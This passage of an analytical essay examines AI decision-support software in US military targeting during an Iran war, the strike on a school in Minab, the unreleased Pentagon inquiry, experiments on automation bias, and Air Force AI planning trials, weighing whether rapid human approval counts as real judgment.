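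Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, was more worried about the decision itself. He told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, and that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software combines so much of that intelligence. He didn't give a review time, and nobody else has published one for Iran. Both men may be right about different targets. More review time would probably help most with a vehicle found during the battle, while checking old assumptions would have helped most at Minab.

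### Cooper's memo and the unreleased inquiry

On 26 May, almost three months after the strike, Admiral Cooper sent a memo to Central Command's forces. "Protecting civilian life is part of our culture as a professional fighting force," he wrote, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*. He applied this to "every target nomination", strike and engagement, and told them to "exercise judgment before you employ your weapons". He also argued that obeying the law of war makes a force more lethal.

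Cooper's spokesman called the memo a "general reminder" and did not connect it to Minab. It may also have been a response to Defense Secretary Hegseth, who had promised "no stupid rules of engagement" on the third day of the war. Cooper had promised in March that humans would make the "final decisions", and the memo extended the duty to judge back to the nomination of a target. At Minab, judgment was most needed at nomination, because the school was already labelled as part of a base by the time of final approval.

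The passages that Breaking Defense published state a duty but give no procedure for meeting it. A rule against striking any fixed target that an analyst hasn't checked in the previous 30 days, for example, would be easier to enforce, and investigators could tell from the log whether anyone had broken it. Cooper may have issued such orders separately, since Central Command would have good reason to classify them.

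The inquiry might reveal whether he did. The Pentagon gave it to a general from outside Central Command and has not released the general's name. Members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. That control makes the inquiry less independent than it looks, because the general was examining Central Command's own work. In July, CNN also reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review connected with the strike (The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

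On 13 July, lawmakers publicly demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali (2026)). It had still not done so by 26 November, nine months after the strike. Some of the delay may be legitimate, since interviews take time and a report on targeting contains secrets that Iran could use while the fighting continues. But an official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). The Pentagon could publish some details without telling Iran much about how to hide its launchers. These include the date of the last check on the building, the number of people who dismissed the alert and the time each of them spent on the target.

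## Whether approval at these rates is human judgment

Officers presumably approved the entry for the school in Minab, so by the usual official description a human decided to attack it. Critics of AI targeting object that this description is worth little if the person approving had no real chance of noticing the mistake. They put the argument in different ways, but it usually has four steps:

1. To judge a strike, a person has to understand what the target is and whom the attack is likely to harm, and has to be able to refuse.
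2. That takes some minimum of time and information.
3. The rates that the Army wants don't leave that minimum.
4. Approval at those rates is therefore not judgment, even though a person gives it.

Dorsey and Bo, two international lawyers, studied reports of how Israel has used AI decision-support systems since October 2023. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), they argue that the software now does so much of the identifying, selecting and nominating of targets that it can constrain or even exclude "meaningful human involvement" in decisions with legal consequences. They therefore reject the common view that it merely helps people decide.

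Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, argues that data-driven targeting gives operators a feeling of superhuman perception and moral certainty, which makes doubt seem unnecessary. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, points out that a weapon can hit exactly where its crew aimed even when the people there are not who the staff think they are. Better sensors and missiles make strikes more precise without settling who counts as an enemy.

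Other recent work focuses on time. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that recommendations can be hard to verify independently under time pressure. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, predicts that judgment will become "increasingly procedural rather than genuinely reflective". Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House fears approval could become "a mere formality".

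The Israeli evidence is disputed. Early press reports described people approving targets within seconds. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think these reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept. If so, the commanders exercised judgment, though possibly very bad judgment, when they set that level.

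### Judgment exercised in advance

Defenders of MSS can also argue that approval of an American strike can be quick because analysts, lawyers and commanders have already done most of the judging.

Two officers could each approve the same strike on a bunker in four seconds, even if one had spent a week on the file, asked how the analyst located the bunker and learned which nearby houses were occupied, while the other had never seen the file before. Their log entries and approval times would be the same, so neither would show which officer knew the file.

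The two officers differ in how they would have responded to different facts. Suppose the latest image had shown families sheltering at the bunker's entrance. The officer who knew the file would probably have stopped, because the image would have clashed with everything learned during the week. The other might well have approved the strike anyway. On this view, a decision is a judgment if it depends on the facts that ought to matter, and how long the officer spends on the final look is only weak evidence of that.

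Four seconds can therefore be enough, and critics are wrong to treat every short approval as thoughtless. But they can fairly reply that a week's work covers only facts that haven't changed since, and at Minab the most important fact had changed years earlier. The person approving the target is also often not the one who knows the file, and so may know only the doubts that someone else wrote down.

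Rules set in advance can also replace the judgment they were supposed to guide. The US military used to set "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a more senior officer. These were not legal limits on civilian deaths, but an officer with a cut-off of ten may come to see nine as acceptable, even when the target is a single truck and nine deaths would plainly be excessive. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018.

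The legal test of excessive harm also applies to each attack separately. Even if a commander has decided beforehand how much it matters to destroy rocket launchers, nobody can know that early who will be in the warehouse next to one. Somebody therefore has to find out close to the time of the strike, or at least consider what they don't know.

### Targets that look routine

An experienced artillery officer can understand some targets in a few seconds, such as a tank firing from an empty desert ridge. In such a case, a compulsory five-minute wait would not improve the officer's judgment and might get soldiers killed.

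Critics have not said what the minimum review time is. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a discussion recorded about three months into the war, Steven Feldstein asked whether seventy seconds or a couple of minutes would be enough, but did not answer. He also used seventy seconds as the approximate time per decision at 1,000 strikes a day. The correct figure is 86 seconds, and only if one person reviews every strike in turn for 24 hours. This is a calculation, and nobody has published a measured time for a real review in the Iran war.

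The critics' better reply is that people often can't know a case is routine until they have looked at it. The officer can see that the ridge is empty. An old database entry for a building on a naval base also looks routine, but someone who reads only the entry won't learn that the building is now a school.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who worked on Project Maven in its early days, spoke at the same event. He assumed that the Minab target "probably was approved very quickly" because it was on a standing list, and he attributed the error to people, not AI. Feldstein suspected a bias toward accepting the information as presented. Neither had inside knowledge of the case. If they are right, the entry's ordinary appearance added to the danger, because nobody had a reason to spend more time on it.

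A unit that wants to review easy targets quickly needs a way to identify them that doesn't depend on the model's label. It could use the distance to the nearest houses, the date of the last human check and the number of independent sensors that agree. The model's confidence score is already available in the software, but it is unreliable for this purpose because a good decoy also gets a high score.

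If a reviewer has approved 200 targets in a row and one in 100 of the targets that reach the reviewer is wrong, the chance that all 200 were right is about 13 percent, so the reviewer is probably missing mistakes. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is about 82 percent, and the record is very little evidence either way. Interpreting this record, like any refusal rate, requires knowing the error rate of the staff who prepare the targets.

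An officer also needs more than a button on the screen to be able to refuse a target. If officers have to justify every refusal to a general who wants more targets, but never have to justify an approval, they have a reason not to refuse. Shanahan said that in every American conflict, after about two weeks of working through the planned target list, people start to hear "find more targets". He worried that this pressure, combined with AI, could lead to rubber-stamping.

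### What happens to the time that software saves

The simplest reply to the charge that there is no time for judgment is that the software mostly removes other work. Drew Cukor estimated that analysts spent only 3 percent of their time on analysis. If he is right, there was a lot of room for improvement. CSIS conclude that MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The claim that it can do so is justified, but CSIS infer this from how the software works and cite no test of the quality of the decisions.

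Cukor's estimate also implies that if software did all the gathering, the same analysts could handle at most 33 times as many targets without spending less time analysing each one. The anonymous NGA official described a tenfold gain from computer vision and a fivefold gain from language models, which multiply to 50. If a staff handled 50 times as many targets in the same hours, each target would get only two-thirds of the analysis time it got before. Both inputs are rough, so the result shows only that analysis time per target can fall even after a huge saving in clerical work.

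The time saved on gathering data is the analysts' time, since the commander who approves targets presumably never spent most of the day on that work. Shanahan said that the approving officer is usually a three-star component commander, and that a dynamic target can go through the process in "single-digit minutes". If each target took five minutes of the commander's attention, the commander could approve 12 an hour. A force that wanted hundreds of approvals an hour would have to delegate them to many lower-ranking officers or have the commander approve whole lists.

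A third thought experiment is about how a staff uses the time it saves. A cell reviews 60 targets a day at ten minutes each, and 2 percent of those it approves are wrong. New software halves the review time without making the review worse. The cell can use the five minutes saved to check each target against a second source, which catches half of the remaining mistakes, or it can review twice as many targets. For simplicity, the thought experiment assumes that the cell approves every target except the mistakes it catches.

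| | Before | More checking | More targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets a day | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Minutes for each | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Share wrong | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Wrong targets a day | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The same software leads to four times as many wrong targets under the second policy as under the first. A person approves each target under both policies, so the official description would be equally true of both.

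Tools for the first policy exist. Palantir's Target Workbench, which the Air Force uses, has optional AI that scans documents and other data for signs of civilians near a target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Shanahan would love analysts and weapons specialists to get "a little bit more time back in their lives to review things". He used to say this all the time, but he is no longer sure, because the pressure to "do more, do more, do more" has become so intense.

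The way the military measures success can add to that pressure. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, lists time as "the most compelling performance metric" for AI in targeting, and in the same list insists that commanders remain the final arbiters of lethal force. These positions are compatible in principle, but a targeting cell whose commander grades it on time has little reason to use the minutes it saves to check a second source.

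Volume matters even when accuracy improves. The number of wrong targets equals the number of targets multiplied by the error rate:

100 targets × 4% = 4 wrong targets

1,000 targets × 2% = 20 wrong targets

The error rate has halved but the number of targets has risen tenfold, so people who live where the bombs fall would experience five times as many mistakes. An officer who looks at one target at a time would see only that each is half as likely to be wrong.

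This counts against faster targeting only if speed increases the total number of targets. If the force would have struck the same 1,000 targets anyway, but over ten weeks and at the old error rate, it would have made 40 errors instead of 20. Destroying launchers sooner could also save the people the launchers would have hit. But Shanahan expressed doubts about "bragging" of 1,000 targets a day and said ten might be enough if they were the right ten, which suggests that at least some of the volume is additional.

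Even with the same total, a faster campaign gives the staff less chance to learn from their first mistakes. If they take two days to discover that a database is out of date, they can still correct the rest of the list in a ten-week campaign, but not if the force struck everything on the first day.

### Experiments on accepting AI advice

Both sides make assumptions about how people treat advice from a machine. People may rely on software more than its accuracy justifies, which is called automation bias, or reject it despite evidence that it would do better, which is called algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both in roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

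Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with partly or fully hidden features and a limit of ten or seven seconds. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received advice from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also described the adviser as either having "extensive testing and training" or still being tested. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and participants could keep or change their answer.

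Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the middle group's higher rate to a beginner's overconfidence, in which people know enough to trust the technology but not enough to recognise its limits. People who did better during practice were generally less likely to change their answers.

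Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The participants were barely better than guessing, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice when guessing would give 2.5, so many of them may have been sensible to take advice. The experiment is good evidence that knowledge of AI affects how people use it, but it doesn't show how often a trained analyst would accept a false detection.

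In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed that advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for the comparison group.

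Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences. This large gap fits the theory that training helps, but the researchers say they can't prove training caused it. The public took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common, and cadets differ from other young people in many ways besides their AI lessons.

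Both groups kept their original answer after receiving correct AI advice in about 45 percent of cases, which the study counts as algorithm aversion. The totals suggest that this includes people whose correct answer the AI had agreed with, so the figure probably overstates distrust of the AI. Rejecting correct advice can still be deadly, so a human power to refuse does not always protect civilians. Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system of the warship *Vincennes* had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

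The results apply only partly to MSS. The participants looked at the aircraft and answered before they saw any advice, whereas an MSS user usually sees the model's box and label first, which makes it harder to form an independent view. The test also measured only whether people changed a right answer to a wrong one, so it could not show what happens when software leaves something out and nobody thinks to look for it.

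The advice in the experiment was also wrong far more often than a good model would be. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from over-reliance when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If this is true of targeting, reviewers may become less alert as detection models improve. The total number of errors could still fall, but reviewers would catch a smaller share of them.

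An easy change would make MSS more like the experiment. For a sample of targets, the software could hide the model's label until the analyst had written down what the image showed. This would take longer, but it would let a unit measure how often its analysts disagree with the model and which turns out to be right.

### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), that compared people and AI tools at planning military operations. The Air Force claimed that in the first trial AI made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made. The later trials produced more detailed figures.

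| Trial | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under one minute; 97% viable for the best tool |

In DASH 2, six companies and one military team had two weeks to write software that chose the best available weapons for targets someone had already identified. This is close to what MSS does when it ranks weapons. A participant told DefenseScoop that the process took about ten minutes without the tools (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025).

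Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Reading all 6,000 in that hour would have allowed 0.6 seconds for each. The tools ranked their recommendations, so a person could look at only the top few. That is a sensible way to use them, but the person then chooses only among the options the software ranked highest and never considers the hundreds of others for each problem.

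The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance", but Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Both can be true, since the people made mistakes too. The software's errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and a reviewer in a hurry would find them hard to catch.

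DASH 3 was more favourable to the software. Six companies and an Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British personnel on problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting ship. The figures of 97 and 48 percent in the table come from Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account. The comparison favours AI because it compares the best of several tools with human performance in general.

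Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, listed other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up all the briefing data before the test. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

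Producing possible plans is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan troops can carry out. If software did all 13 steps and got each right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about two-thirds of the finished plans would be free of errors. The Air Force has since combined tools from the three trials in a two-week experiment, described in the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. This is the right next test because errors can build up when one tool uses another's output.

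The trials are fairly good evidence that software can help match weapons to targets and work out routes, fuel and timing, but almost no evidence about whether a person who approves a plan is exercising judgment. A plan counted as viable if it made tactical sense, so a viable plan can still send a missile to a school. The trials also did not measure how many bad plans a person would catch while approving plans at the software's pace.

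People under pressure, with about 20 pages of new documents to remember, made plans that failed more than half the time, so leaving all the work to people is not automatically safer. But their poor result also supports the critics' claim that judgment needs time and familiar information. They had 19 minutes, and an officer who has to review an unfamiliar target in one minute may be under similar stress.

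### Training, testing and limits on use

Emelia Probasco and colleagues at CSET think that whether a person's approval involves judgment depends on the military training users to recognise the system's mistakes, testing it in realistic conditions and limiting it to tasks it can do reliably. Their view falls between those of the critics and the officials, since they don't assume that approval guarantees judgment or that AI advice rules it out. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend that expert teams introduce the software, and that command centres use it during real operations to build a community of experienced users and give feedback to engineers.

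Shanahan is more cautious about learning in real operations. He would prefer a period of experiments before the newest AI models help to rank targets or suggest plans, and he doubts that the Pentagon has done the independent evaluation that the companies recommend. Experimenting first seems better for targeting, where mistakes made while learning may kill people, though learning on the job is much easier to defend for supply forecasts.

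The 2026 article *Stop Saying "AI"* proposes judging particular systems instead of military AI as a whole, and it treats software that processes intelligence separately from software that nominates targets. A unit could apply this distinction by letting models search images at any speed while limiting how quickly anyone turns the results into nominations.

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026), a US Army War College monograph, says in its foreword that an advantage over the enemy will come from systems that "expose uncertainty" and "encourage critical inquiry", not from replacing military judgment with faster computation. For MSS, that could mean showing the analyst's doubts next to the approval button on a target card.

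Critics can fairly reply that training doesn't give people more time to decide. The cadets did better than the public, but they had one simple picture to look at and a guide to compare it with. A well-trained commander who had to rule alone on 1,000 targets in an hour would have less than four seconds for each, too little to open the image and read the file. Testing is limited in a similar way, because results at ten minutes per target are weak evidence of how the same staff would perform at one minute.

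Limits on use address the critics' objection more directly. The argument that approval is not judgment is strongest for targets that nobody examined beforehand, that the approver can't see clearly and that arrive faster than the staff can check them. It is much weaker for a bunker that analysts have studied for a week and checked again that morning. A command could base its limits on this difference, for example by capping how many new targets one officer may approve in an hour and requiring a fresh human check for any building in a town.

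Under such a cap, some launchers would survive and fire in a large battle because the officer had reached the limit. A commander might reasonably lift the cap while missiles were landing on the unit, but would then have to decide openly to accept a higher risk of error. Without a cap, a staff can reach the same level of risk gradually, as busy days leave less and less time for each target.
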